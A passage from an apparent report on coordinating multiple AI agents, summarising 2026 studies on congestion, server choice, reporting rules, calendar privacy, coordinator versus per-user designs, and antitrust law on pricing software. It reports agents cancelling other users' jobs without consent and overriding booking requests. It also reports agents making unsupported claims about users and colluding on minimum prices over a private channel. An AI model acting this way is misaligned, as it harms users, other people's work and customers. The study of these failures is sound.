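Without a bulletin, almost every agent changed roads each day, so the crowd moved back and forth. With the warning, about 96% of the agents used the same road and stayed there until the researchers stopped on day 100. The agents often cited other drivers switching as a reason, although such explanations don't prove how a model reached its choice. On a typical day, 47 agents spent 95 minutes on the crowded road, and any one of them could have cut this to 26 minutes if it alone had switched. Even a purely selfish agent should have switched, so selfishness doesn't explain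 this failure.

People responded differently from the agents. In 12 groups of 20 people, average travel time was about 62 minutes, whether they received travel times or the tip with the warning. Some people consistently took the recommended road, others consistently avoided it, and the two tendencies roughly balanced out. In the matching groups of agents, 98 of 100 avoided the recommended road on more than 90% of days.

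When people and agents shared the roads, the people learned to use the road the agents avoided. In groups of 15 agents and five people, the people took that road 91% of the time and their trips averaged 44 minutes, while the agents' trips averaged 80 minutes. If the agents had been acting for users, those users would have been worse off than the people who chose for themselves.

Warning a minority of agents worked better than warning all or none. In groups of 20, the agents who were not warned received yesterday's travel times. The average travel time was 71 minutes with no agents warned, 65 with five warned, 80 with 15 warned and 95 with all warned. The few warned agents avoided the recommended road, which offset the others' tendency to crowd onto it.

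The size of the effect depended on the model. The warning added only about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Letting GPT-5.4 mini reason before choosing reduced its time under the warning to 70–75 minutes. But GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, got stuck on one road at its default reasoning setting even without the warning, and averaged 92 minutes. All the prompts also told agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged this second-guessing.

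### Nine agents, two servers and a different number for each

In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, the same research team (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) found a similar problem with accurate data. They gave nine agents one job each and one last chance to run it. Server A could complete six jobs and server B two. The status report still listed A as down, but every agent also saw a record of a successful request to A and knew that A would stay up once it had recovered. The researchers told each agent to complete its own job.

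Sending seven jobs to A and two to B would complete eight. In four of the five models tested, nearly all the agents chose A, which completed six jobs and left B idle. These agents also failed by their own selfish standard, because if the other eight all choose A, the ninth has a six-in-nine chance of success there but would be certain to succeed at B. The fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, sent too many jobs to B and completed fewer than five on average.

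The researchers then added a number to each agent's prompt without saying what it was for. In one version, all nine agents in a group received the same number, and in another they received different ones. The table shows the average number of jobs completed.

| Model | No number | Same number for all nine | A different number for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
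| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Both versions used the same prompts and differed only in how the prompts were grouped. Sol chose server A almost equally often in both, 160 and 158 times out of 216. The improvement therefore came from differences within each group.

Agents that run on the same model and receive identical data have the same probability of making each choice. If they all strongly prefer server A, they crowd it. Even if each agent chose A with the best possible probability, 74%, they would complete only 7.4 jobs on average, because the split would vary by chance. Making the same choice is useful when agents have to meet or agree on a number, but harmful when they have to spread out. The observation links also made agents more alike over time by letting them copy one another.

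Random numbers helped only the models that used them to vary their choices. An explicit rule that sent agents with numbers below 0.22 to server B and the rest to server A raised the average to 7.46 for both Sol and Haiku. A version that gave instructions only to agents with low numbers lowered Luna's average from 6.25 to 5.25, because too many of the remaining agents also chose B. The complete rule did no better for Luna. If the agents follow instructions reliably, fixed numbers are better than random ones. Numbering the agents from 1 to 9 and sending 8 and 9 to server B and the rest to A would complete eight jobs every time.

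Crowding is sometimes harmless. If n jobs are waiting, the servers can complete a and b jobs per round and h rounds remain, then the loss when everyone chooses A is

min(n, h(a + b)) − min(n, ha)

Here the formula gives 8 − 6 = 2 jobs. With only six jobs waiting, or with a second round, it would give zero. Haiku's results matched the formula in every setting the researchers tried.

### What agents lose when data is hidden

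The same study also shows why hiding data can hurt performance. In a longer version, 16 agents had to discover that server A had recovered while the status report still listed it as down. When the agents could see how many requests had succeeded, one agent's success alerted the rest. In this test, Haiku missed 20% of deadlines with the counts visible and 74% with them hidden.

But when neither server had failed, the jobs finished later if the agents could see the same counts than if the counts were hidden. With the counts visible, all 16 agents in every Luna group first chose server A, the ten that were turned away all moved to B, and the eight still waiting all went back to A.

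Agents also benefited from knowing how conditions could change. Adding a 69-word explanation that A might start out unavailable, recover once and then stay up reduced Luna's missed deadlines from 61% to 7%. A similarly long reminder of the existing rules reduced them only to 52%. The explanation gave agents a reason to try A, and without that reason they might have had no success to share.

Sharing plans is the most direct way to prevent duplicated work. In the earlier example with two tokens, an agent can more easily leave the better token to its partner if it knows where the partner is heading. A shared list of claimed tasks similarly shows coding agents which repairs are taken before two of them start on the same one.

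### Which reporting rule repairs which failure

Sharing more won't help if agents leave out crucial facts or repeat false ones. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) tested whether groups with these problems need a more capable model or better reporting rules. In one task, 16 clues together identified which of 12 answers was right, but no agent saw enough clues to work it out alone. The table shows which rule addressed each failure.

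| Failure | Reporting rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agents hold different pieces of the answer | Give every clue to some agent and pool the reports | 26% correct with few clues covered, 100% with all covered |
| Some reports are false or malformed | Check each report against its source | 100% correct with checks, 0% without |
| Several agents repeat one error | Look for independent evidence instead of counting votes | A small model with the rule beat a much larger one without it by 68 percentage points |
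| Newer facts have replaced old ones | Keep a current record of which report replaces which | Small gains, clear in only one of three models |
| Agents may lie for private gain | Audit some reports against evidence | 27% correct without audits, 54% with a tenth of reports audited |

The checks have to test whether a report is true. In a separate experiment, checking reports against their sources gave accuracy 50 percentage points higher than checking only their format. Audits achieved nothing when the auditor couldn't recognise a false report, however severe the penalty. The audit figures come from simulated reporters that could learn to lie. When Han gave language models the chance to lie, they reported honestly in all 2,400 decisions, so a designer should look for evidence of lying before adding audits.

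A more capable model can make some rules unnecessary. In three settings where the prompt already contained all the relevant information, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained nothing from the rules, while DeepSeek V3.2 still gained a lot. But no model can use information it never receives. How a group presents its evidence can also matter. Models answered 7 percentage points more questions correctly when they received the same selected passages as an ordered list rather than as a structured summary.

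### The cost in privacy

Data that helps the group may also reveal things a user wants to keep private. *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured this with five agents that each managed a private calendar. The agents had to schedule five meetings in sequence, each with three participants. Moving an existing appointment added a penalty, and the best plan kept the total low. Seven language models took part in mixed groups.

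To measure leakage, the researchers asked each agent after every round what it believed about the others' calendars. They then added up, over all the time slots, how far its beliefs had moved from a 50–50 guess towards the truth. The true leakage is probably higher, since a separate check of the agents' messages found more. The table shows the results when some appointments carry a higher penalty for being moved than others. Lower is better in the last three columns.

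| Model | Meetings scheduled | Avoidable cost | Unevenness of the burden | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84% | 0.38 | 0.96 | 15.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84% | 0.43 | 0.91 | 12.9 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 79% | 0.53 | 0.66 | 8.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 0.36 | 0.75 | 8.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 0.59 | 0.72 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 77% | 1.49 | 1.38 | 4.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0.24 | 0.63 | 3.5 |

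The models that revealed more generally scheduled more meetings. This suggests a trade-off between privacy and scheduling, but seven models are too few to establish one. The link was weaker when every appointment cost the same to move. Revealing little didn't always lead to a costly or unfair schedule. Llama and GPT-5.4 Mini both revealed little and scheduled about the same number of meetings, but GPT-5.4 Mini had by far the highest avoidable cost and the most uneven burden. Zou and colleagues warn that an agent that stays silent to protect its user can leave the others without the cost information they need to share the burden fairly.

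Conventional scheduling programs show the options more clearly. In one method, each participant tells the organiser how inconvenient every time slot is, which helps find convenient times but reveals a great deal. In another, participants reveal only whether they can make a proposed time. A third lets the designer limit how many time slots each agent offers, which reveals less but often produces a less convenient schedule. None of these methods requires agents to reveal why someone is busy. An agent can report that moving an appointment would be very inconvenient without mentioning that it is medical.

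### A procedure for sharing data

1. **Decide what to share.** For each item, name an action that it could improve. Knowing that Nadia's results are needed on Monday could lead Omar's agent to pause his checks, while the names of the executives who will read them could not. Include how conditions may change, because old reports can otherwise discourage agents from trying something that now works.

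2. **Work out what happens if every agent reacts in the same way.** If the resource has room for all of them, or they benefit from acting alike, tell everyone. Otherwise, limit who receives the data or give the agents a way to spread out.

3. **Choose who receives it.** Where free-riding pays, consider sending individual records to an auditor and only totals to the other agents. If agents need to observe one another, avoid isolated clusters. For a warning about congestion, try several shares of recipients, since the best share depends on the model. Plans need particular care between competing firms, which could use them to collude against their customers.

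4. **Choose the form.** Send the least revealing version that still supports the decision, such as a cost or a priority from 1 to 3 instead of a reason. Add the time and source of each report so that agents can recognise old news and repeated claims, and check important reports against their sources.

5. **Break the symmetry.** If agents have to spread out, give each one a different place and a complete rule for using it. Alternatively, let them choose in turn and see what earlier agents have claimed. On the cluster, each agent could give its jobs a priority and an estimated token cost. The agents would then claim tokens in order of priority, starting with Nadia's, until the remaining budget could not cover another job.

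## Choosing between one agent for the whole group and one agent per user

Agents need to communicate much less when a single coordinator receives every user's request and acts for everyone. Paliskara and colleagues compared this design with teams in which each user has a separate agent. The coordinators achieved better results for the group in all four simulated settings. But some teams outperformed their coordinators after the researchers added a few sentences to the agents' instructions, so giving each user an agent doesn't necessarily make the group worse off.

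### Four settings and three designs

The study covers 77 scenarios in four settings: a shared token budget, a queue of software changes awaiting release, a clinic's calendar, and group bookings for meals and trips. In each one, users' requests compete for something scarce but leave room for a sensible compromise. The researchers chose requests that a current model can handle on its own, so that failures would mostly reflect poor coordination. They plan to release all but the three software-queue scenarios as a benchmark called MAMUBench.

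They compared a coordinator with two kinds of team. In a *peer-to-peer team*, each user has a separate agent and the agents can message one another. A *silent team* is the same, but its agents can't send messages. The table compares coordinators with peer-to-peer teams for two of Anthropic's Claude models. Its first two rows give the value achieved as a percentage of the value of the best possible plan.

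| Setting | Scenarios | Measure of success | Opus 5: coordinator, team | Sonnet 5: coordinator, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 25 | Value of the finished jobs | 64%, 30% | 32%, 12% |
| Software queue | 3 | Value of the changes released in time | 92%, 81% | 93%, 78% |
| Clinic | 24 | Urgent patients seen in time, with any displaced patient rebooked | 84%, 71% | 74%, 65% |
| Group bookings | 25 | Bookings that honour one user's particular request | 88%, 44% | 75%, 37% |

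The researchers also ran GPT-5.6-sol, GPT-5.6-terra and Qwen3.8-max in some of the settings. On the token budget, each model's coordinator beat its peer-to-peer team in 18 to 22 of the 25 scenarios.

### Token budget: most agents never act

In one of the token-budget scenarios, Nadia, Viktor, Omar and Rosa share a cluster, and the budget drains unless an agent stops the less valuable jobs. Opus 5's teams achieved 30% of the best possible value when the agents could send messages, and 7% when they could not.

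A smaller share of agents acted at least once in larger teams. With Sonnet 5, the share fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen, and with GPT-5.6-sol it fell from 82% to 25%. In 96% of the sixteen-agent runs with GPT-5.6-terra, no agent tried to change anything in the last third of the night. A statistical analysis linked the larger teams' lower scores to low participation, late starts and especially tokens spent on jobs that never finished. The larger teams also faced different scenarios, so size may not explain the whole decline in scores.

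Some models' agents intervened too freely instead. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run on average, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. Runs where this happened usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, but the score counts only the value of finished jobs, not the harm to users whose work someone else's agent cancelled.

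The most effective fix was the team lead from the first section, which was instructed to direct the budget to where it did the most good and not to aim for equal shares. Every version of the lead improved on the leaderless team at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. When the lead was also told to rank jobs strictly by their value relative to the resources they used, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator, whether the lead alone could change jobs or only gave advice. This did not hold for teams of sixteen.

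Two further instructions added almost nothing. One told the lead to release any tokens it was holding in reserve, and the other told the users' agents to follow its decisions. There is also less evidence for Sonnet 5, because provider errors forced the researchers to discard many of its runs, including 121 of the 200 four-user runs in which a lead with sole control ranked jobs by value.

### Software queue: no agreed order

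In the software setting, four users each want a fix included in a release. Every fix has to pass automated tests on one or two shared machines, and there isn't enough machine time for all of them. In the hardest scenario, the fixes need 130 minutes of testing but the release closes after 105. The best plan is to release three fixes and drop the least important one.

For any two fixes that a team released, the more valuable one went first only 19% to 49% of the time, compared with 97% to 100% for the coordinator. The researchers tried several ways to correct this. The table gives average scores over the three scenarios.

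| Design | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 92% | 93% |
| Team with no repair | 81% | 78% |
| Agents know the release manager's priority order | 96% | 83% |
| Agents know the order, and the last fix must drop out | 81% | 98% |
| Lead and agents know the order | 76% | 83% |
| Lead and agents know the order, and the lead drops the last fix at once | 97% | 97% |
| Agents have a charter to treat the fixes as one release | 84% | 80% |
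| Charter, plus a rule for judging value | 96% | 85% |

A lead doesn't help without guidance. In the hardest scenario, adding one without instructions on how to choose cut the score from 65% to 38% for Opus 5 and from 55% to 44% for Sonnet 5. The two models also needed different repairs, because Opus 5's agents did well knowing only the priority order, while Sonnet 5's also needed an instruction that the last fix had to drop out. Except for the plain charter, each repair in the table was tested in only four or five runs per scenario, so small differences between them mean little.

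### Clinic: agents won't move a routine appointment

The clinic's calendar is full, so to fit in an urgent patient in time, an agent has to move someone's routine appointment, then rebook and notify that person. Each caller has a separate agent, so teams have 17 to 52 agents.

In one scenario, a 77-year-old man who takes the blood thinner warfarin rings one agent to postpone next week's blood test. His daughter rings a different agent about her inhaler and mentions that a dentist has just put her father on an antibiotic. According to his medical record, he needs a blood test on the same day he starts any medicine that interacts with warfarin. Neither call alone shows that his case is urgent. In another version, he explains all of this himself.

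Comparing these two versions isolates the effect of information, because the agents have the same goals and powers in both. The table shows how far the peer-to-peer teams fell behind their coordinators, in percentage points.

| Model | Gap when facts are scattered across calls | Gap when one call has all the facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 36 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 25 | 0 |
| Sonnet 5 | 15 | 4 |
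| Opus 5 | 14 | 12 |
| Qwen3.8-max | 8 | 10 |

Scattered facts account for most of the gap for three of the models. By contrast, in 80% of the scattered cases in which Opus 5's agents missed an urgent patient, some agent had all the facts by the end of the morning. Most often they had booked the patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Sonnet 5's agents more often offered a place on the waiting list, self-care advice or a referral to the emergency department.

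Messages didn't help much here. Opus 5's silent team did better than its peer-to-peer team, 81% to 69.5%, on the runs the researchers compared. But agents on the silent teams could still share information, since every agent could read and write notes on patients' records.

Stricter booking instructions closed the gap. They told agents to do the following:

- Look for a routine appointment to move before offering an alternative to a same-day visit.
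- Act on information about a patient even if it comes from another caller.
- Book an urgent patient before ending the call.

With all three instructions, the Opus 5 team's success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above its coordinator's 84.3%. The Sonnet 5 team's rate rose from 65.3% to 91.8%, above its coordinator's 74.2%. When the researchers replaced the instruction about other callers with one to search the calendar only once, the Opus 5 team did about as well, but the Sonnet 5 team's rate was only 82.9%.

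The coordinators never received these instructions and might also have improved with them. The results therefore show that a well-instructed team can beat a coordinator with ordinary instructions, not that a team is the better design.

### Group bookings: ordering before reading

In the last setting, groups of four, eight or sixteen people share a food order, a restaurant reservation or a trip. One user makes a request that affects what the others can have. For example, Darius has coeliac disease and asks for two plain gluten-free side dishes so that his colleagues can spend the rest of the $92 budget on proper meals. An order that respects his wishes costs $91.90.

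The peer-to-peer teams honoured such requests about half as often as the coordinators did, and the silent teams rarely honoured them. In 94% to 99% of the peer-to-peer runs that ended in a booking, the request was sent to the agent that made the booking, but that agent received it in only 47% to 67% of them. The software delivered a message only after the recipient had finished its current turn, so an agent could fill the cart and pay while the message waited. Agents honoured the request in 56% to 68% of cases when they had received it, and in 19% to 36% when they had not.

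Agents also interfered with one another. In 65% to 77% of the peer-to-peer runs, at least one agent made a change that went against the request, such as removing the item the user wanted. One Sonnet 5 run contained 519 such changes. In more than half of the runs with the Claude models, an agent made an unsupported claim about a user. The experiments did not establish that either behaviour caused the poor results.

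The repairs were tested by rerunning peer-to-peer runs that had failed. Many of these runs succeeded when rerun without a repair, so the baseline for judging the repairs is the first row of the table, which shows reruns with no repair.

| Change | Opus 5 runs that now succeeded | Sonnet 5 runs that now succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead can check out | 47.4% | 29.4% |
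| No checkout while the agent has unread messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |
| The same block, plus notes on each person's items and a sign-off from each agent | 78.9% | 72.0% |

Giving a lead sole control of the checkout did not help, presumably because a lead can also pay before reading its messages. In new runs, written house rules raised the success rate from 44% to 58% for Opus 5 and from 37% to 61% for Sonnet 5, still well below the coordinators' rates. One rule told agents not to change another user's items without first hearing from that user's agent, but when agents made harmful changes to someone else's items, they still broke this rule more than 90% of the time.

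### How much of the gap comes from goals

A coordinator differs from a team in its goal, data and control. The repairs help separate the effects of these differences, although most of them changed more than one thing.

The evidence is strongest for data. Collecting the facts in one call removed most of the clinic gap for three models, and letting agents exchange messages raised Opus 5's score on the token budget from 7% to 30%. Neither these changes nor the block on unread messages altered the agents' goals. One method of adjusting for whether the booking agent had received the request reduced the block's benefit to 10 percentage points for Opus 5 and 17 for Sonnet 5, and another gave smaller figures. This suggests much of the benefit came from getting the message to the agent in time.

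Giving one agent sole control seems to have mattered less. On the token budget, a lead that only gave advice was enough for teams of four and eight to beat the coordinator. In the group bookings, restricting checkout to a lead made no difference.

The software queue is the closest test of a collective goal, because the agents in its teams already had instructions to release the most valuable set of fixes. The coordinator had the same instructions, yet the teams scored 11 to 15 points lower. The charter raised the average score by only two or three points, although it stated the collective goal more forcefully and told agents to agree on an order early and rank fixes by value per minute of testing. Opus 5's agents did much better when they also had a rule for judging value. The rule defined value as the consequence the user had described, divided by the testing time the fix still needed, and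 told agents not to play down their own fixes. The collective goal therefore helped little until the agents knew how to rank the fixes.

In the clinic, many agents had the facts they needed but were too reluctant to move a routine appointment for their own urgent patient. This was a bigger problem than selfishness. The agents served the group better when told to advocate for that patient, because the score also required them to rebook the person they displaced.

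On the token budget, the lead introduced a collective goal, a method of ranking jobs and an agent responsible for the whole budget, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these three changes. To do that, researchers would need to test a coordinator with the same instructions as the lead, and also separate agents that see every request and have the coordinator's instruction to do their best for everyone. A lack of clear responsibility can also harm teams that share a goal, as the next section discusses.

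The gaps may differ in size in real offices and clinics, because scripts and language models played the users. The researchers also screened the clinic scenarios during development to make sure a Sonnet 5 coordinator could succeed, which may have favoured coordinators. Claude models judged whether agents had consent and whether their claims had support, and nobody checked those judgements against human ones. The main scores did not depend on these judgements because they came directly from the logs. The values of the jobs and fixes were somewhat arbitrary, but when the researchers rescored the runs with 1,000 random sets of values that kept the same priority order, the number of scenarios the coordinator won rarely changed by more than two for any model.

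### When several agents beat one on a common task

When all the agents work on one task for one user, no interests compete, so comparing them with a single agent shows the benefits and drawbacks of dividing the work. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and design, keeping the tools and prompts the same and matching the computing budgets. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team. The table shows the best team for each type of task.

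| Task | Single agent | Best team | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | +2% |
| Fixing software issues | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2% |
| Planning in a Minecraft-like game | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read the news and another the company's official filings, while a third works out the effect on operations. In the planning game, each step depends on the one before. A single agent could craft an object in three steps, while a team assigned separate agents to look up the recipe and check the inventory, then used much of its computing budget on messages. The lowest-scoring team in this game did not communicate while working and scored 70% below the single agent.

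Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to their results and estimated that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time, but this is only a rough guide. Teams slightly improved on a single agent that already completed 63% of office tasks, while a team with a central organiser did 19% worse on command-line tasks, where a single agent completed only 34%. The model correctly predicted the best design for 87% of the combinations held back for testing, but explained only about 37% of the variation in scores. The newest systems among the 260 combinations were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, although Kim and colleagues report that the designs compared consistently on frontier models outside that set. Later models can do more alone, which may leave teams less room for improvement on the same tasks. Large teams can still be worthwhile on harder problems that divide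 well. For example, many agents worked together on OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026.

Some teams consist of one model playing several roles. In *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, Xu, Koesdwiady and colleagues (2026) had a single agent play each role of automatically designed teams in turn. They prove that the single agent gives the same distribution of results as the team if all the roles use the same model and see the same conversation, and tools respond identically to identical requests. The choice of which role acts next must also depend only on the conversation and the tools' outputs, and any randomness in the model's answers must be the same in both designs.

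In tests with GPT-4o mini, a small older model, one agent usually matched the team. It scored 91.1% on one set of coding problems, compared with the team's 90.1%, but trailed the team 68.4% to 72.1% on one set of questions. Using one agent for those questions cut the estimated cost from $1.44 to $0.53, because it did not have to process the same background again for each role. That estimate assumes ideal reuse of earlier work.

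The proof does not cover agents that serve different users, because each agent starts with information the others lack. A coordinator that replaced them would know more than any one of them. *CooperBench* (2026) tests an intermediate case, in which two coding agents each add a different feature to the same program. Pairs built on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 25% of tasks, about half the rate of a single agent that built both features.

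### When a coordinator is unavailable or unwanted

A coordinator needs access to every user's request and permission to act for all of them. In the calendar tests by Zou and colleagues, no agent could see another user's calendar, so central planning was impossible. Two companies negotiating a contract are unlikely to accept one agent that acts for both. Agents may also meet on a shared website or code repository that nobody designed as a single system, so no one can appoint a coordinator.

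Even when a coordinator is possible, users may not want one, because it learns everyone's private information and has to keep each user's secrets from the others. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that models serving several users did worse when the users' aims conflicted, and that they increasingly failed to protect private information over repeated exchanges. *Harness-MU* (2026) proposes giving each user a private store of information and a fixed level of authority, which limits leaks and settles whose instructions take precedence. But the user with the most authority may not have the greatest need. If Omar outranked Nadia, a coordinator that followed rank would run his dashboard checks before her launch tests.

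A coordinator may also be too slow. In the clinic simulation, the clock moved only when an agent chose to wait, so a coordinator could handle dozens of callers without its work delaying any of them. A real coordinator would need time for each caller, while separate agents could work in parallel. But a coordinator usually uses fewer tokens. Opus 5's peer-to-peer teams use about 3.4 billion tokens to run the 74 MAMUBench scenarios once, out of 5.4 billion for all the designs.

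Users with separate agents can still agree on a lead that gives advice but has no power over their agents, or on a priority order that every agent knows. Both require the users to accept someone's judgement about whose work matters most. A booking site needs no such agreement to stop agents from checking out while they have unread messages. It does not need to know the agents' goals either, but their messages must pass through the site.

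## When agents should keep to individual goals

The most familiar reason for giving agents individual goals is loyalty to the user, but there are others. Selfish agents can take advantage of cooperative ones, sellers whose agents cooperate can overcharge their customers, and agents that work separately may search more widely. None of these reasons is sufficient alone, and some have more to do with the agents' data than with their goals.

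### Loyalty to the user

Suppose a seller would accept $80 for a used server and a buyer would pay up to $100. Any price in between gives the two of them a combined gain of $20, so the price only decides how they divide it. If the seller's agent has an altruism weight of α, it values each extra dollar on the price at

1 − α

because its user gains a dollar and the buyer loses one. At α = 1 this is zero. A fully collective agent would have no objection to selling for $80 when the buyer would have paid $100, and its user could fairly complain.

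A user can also lose while the group gains, as happened to the simulated supplier that Zhang and colleagues made fully cooperative. That is acceptable if one company owns the whole group, but an independent supplier would want a less cooperative agent.

The best argument against individual goals is that agents loyal to their own users can lose deals that both users want. If the seller's agent holds out for $95 and the buyer's for $85, there is no sale, and the users lose the $20 they would have gained between them. Agents with a collective goal would have traded at any price both users would accept. However, failing to sell is also bad for the seller, so this is partly an argument for better negotiators.

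A loyal agent need not be selfish, because it gives other people as much weight as its user wants it to, and for some users that is a lot. Omar and Rosa told their agents that they could give way on a tight night, so an agent that insisted on every one of Omar's dashboard checks would misrepresent him.

### Exploitation in open systems

On an open website or market, a designer cannot make everyone else's agents cooperate. Take the earlier game in which pausing a job costs an agent's own user 2 and gives another user 5. If agents meet in random pairs and a share x of them cooperate, then on average

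cooperator's payoff = 5x − 2

selfish agent's payoff = 5x

The selfish agent's payoff is always 2 higher than the cooperator's. If users keep switching to whichever kind of agent does better, the cooperators disappear, and the average payoff falls from 3, when everyone cooperates, to 0.

A cooperator that earns less than its selfish neighbours may still be better off than if nobody cooperated. This is true here whenever more than 40% of agents cooperate. A company that runs half the agents could therefore benefit from keeping them cooperative, although outsiders would benefit more. A company that runs a tenth of the agents would lose by doing this, unless it found a way to make cooperation profitable.

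Agents can also exploit others by lying. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted sources. One source lied at a fixed rate. The agent was not warned, but it could have found the liar by comparing the reports where they overlapped. At higher rates of lying, Claude Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of the smaller Sonnet models fell to 62%.

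A selfish goal would not have protected these agents, because wanting the best for its own user doesn't help an agent spot a false report. They needed to compare their sources. General distrust would also do harm, as another of Anthropic's tests suggests. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and only one agent knew each decisive fact. Most models' groups chose correctly in only 17% to 36% of cases, and agents that ignored one another's reports could hardly have done better. Mythos 5's groups chose correctly in about 85% of cases, and a single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

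### Rival sellers

The case for individual goals is strongest when the agents' users are supposed to compete. Suppose three sellers can each buy a product for $10. Of 30 customers, 20 would pay up to $20 for it and the other 10 would pay up to $13. In the table, the customers' gain is the most they would have paid minus what they do pay.

| Price | Customers who buy | Sellers' profit | Customers' gain | Total |
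|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 30 | $0 | $230 | $230 |
| $13 | 30 | $90 | $140 | $230 |
| $20 | 20 | $200 | $0 | $200 |

If the sellers' agents share the goal of maximising the sellers' total profit, they will charge $20. Ten customers go without, and the rest gain nothing. If each agent pursues only its own seller's profit, and they compete just once, each can take the whole market by charging slightly less than the others, so they undercut one another until the price is close to $10.

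Individual goals are less reliable when the sellers meet repeatedly. At $20, each of the three earns about $67 a round. A seller that cut its price to $19 would sell to all 20 customers and earn $180 that round, but if its rivals responded by selling at cost, it would earn nothing afterwards. Three rounds at $20 bring in $200, so a selfish seller that expects at least three rounds does better by keeping the price high. With eight sellers, it would have to expect at least eight rounds.

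Anthropic tested this with a standard pricing game. Three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one agent warned the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

The agents then played without any direct communication, and matched one another's prices to the penny using a public listings board. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but the evidence is weaker. Fierce competition can also produce identical prices by driving everyone down to cost, and the write-up doesn't include the level at which prices settled. The private-channel result is clear enough to show that separate goals don't guarantee competition. Whether agents compete also depends on what they can see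 and what they can say to one another.

### The law on shared pricing software

American competition law also depends on more than each firm's goal. McKee's *Opinion of the Court* (2026), in a case about hotel prices, quotes Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which covers any "contract, combination . . ., or conspiracy" that restrains trade. Section 1 is therefore easier to apply to the agents that agreed on minimum prices than to agents that only watch a public board.

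The best-known recent case concerns RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. The federal government and several states sued it in August 2024. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), landlords gave the software private data on leases, renewals and occupancy every day, and it used this data to recommend rents to their competitors. Renters usually compare several buildings before they choose. The department argues that landlords who cannot see one another's private data are more likely to compete for those renters on price.

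The Justice Department proposed a settlement with RealPage in November 2025, and a federal judge approved it in May 2026, as Dixon reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (2026). In July 2026 the department proposed another with Willow Bridge, which manages over 240,000 homes and had used the software. The table compares the terms the department proposed.

| | RealPage | Willow Bridge |
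|---|---|---|
| Using rivals' private data to set a rent | Barred | Barred |
| Training a pricing model on rivals' private data | Only if the data is at least 12 months old | Barred |
| Features that limit rent cuts | RealPage must remove or redesign them | No outside software with rent floors, or with limits on cuts that depend on rivals' rents |
| Supervision | Court-appointed monitor | Yearly audits and access to the code, with a monitor in some circumstances |

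Both settlements restrict the data and the software but leave every landlord free to seek the highest profit. Willow Bridge is also barred from pooling pricing data from different owners, even when it manages buildings for all of them. A designer who wants one coordinator to set prices for competing firms should expect the same objection.

A federal court in Tennessee has approved settlements in renters' own lawsuits, according to Strupp (2026) in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. Other claims continue, and a group of states wants to pursue RealPage despite the federal settlement, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports that a judge in Washington, DC, has cancelled the March 2027 trial date for the city's lawsuit.

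The courts have not settled when shared pricing software breaks the law. In July 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, revived a lawsuit by guests of Atlantic City casino-hotels that used the same pricing software. No federal appeals court had previously let such a claim proceed, and the Ninth Circuit had upheld the dismissal of a similar case about Las Vegas hotels less than a year earlier (Arnold & Porter, *Leaving Las Vegas*, 2026). The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) sees a test emerging from the cases. A claim is likely to survive an early request to dismiss it if competitors allegedly gave the software private data that it pooled to recommend prices, and likely to fail without pooled data. Another law firm, Baker McKenzie (2026), stresses that the Third Circuit did not rule the software unlawful, and that companies do not automatically break the law by using the same pricing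 tool.

States have also passed their own laws, but these face challenges. *Court Ruling Adds Constitutional Wrinkle to Algorithmic Pricing Debate* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that a federal court has blocked part of New York's law on rent-setting algorithms.

In the meantime, the designer of a seller's agent has good reason not to give it rivals' private data or a private channel to rivals' agents. But some cooperation between sellers doesn't hurt buyers. For example, two delivery firms' agents could agree on a common address format, which would save money without affecting how hard the firms compete on price.

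### Searching separately

Agents that pool everything they find may all end up looking in the same place. Anthropic compared two ways of searching 15 software projects for faults. In one, 45 agents shared a forum, reviewed one another's findings and chose where to look. In the other, agents worked separately, each on a part of the code the researchers had assigned to it.

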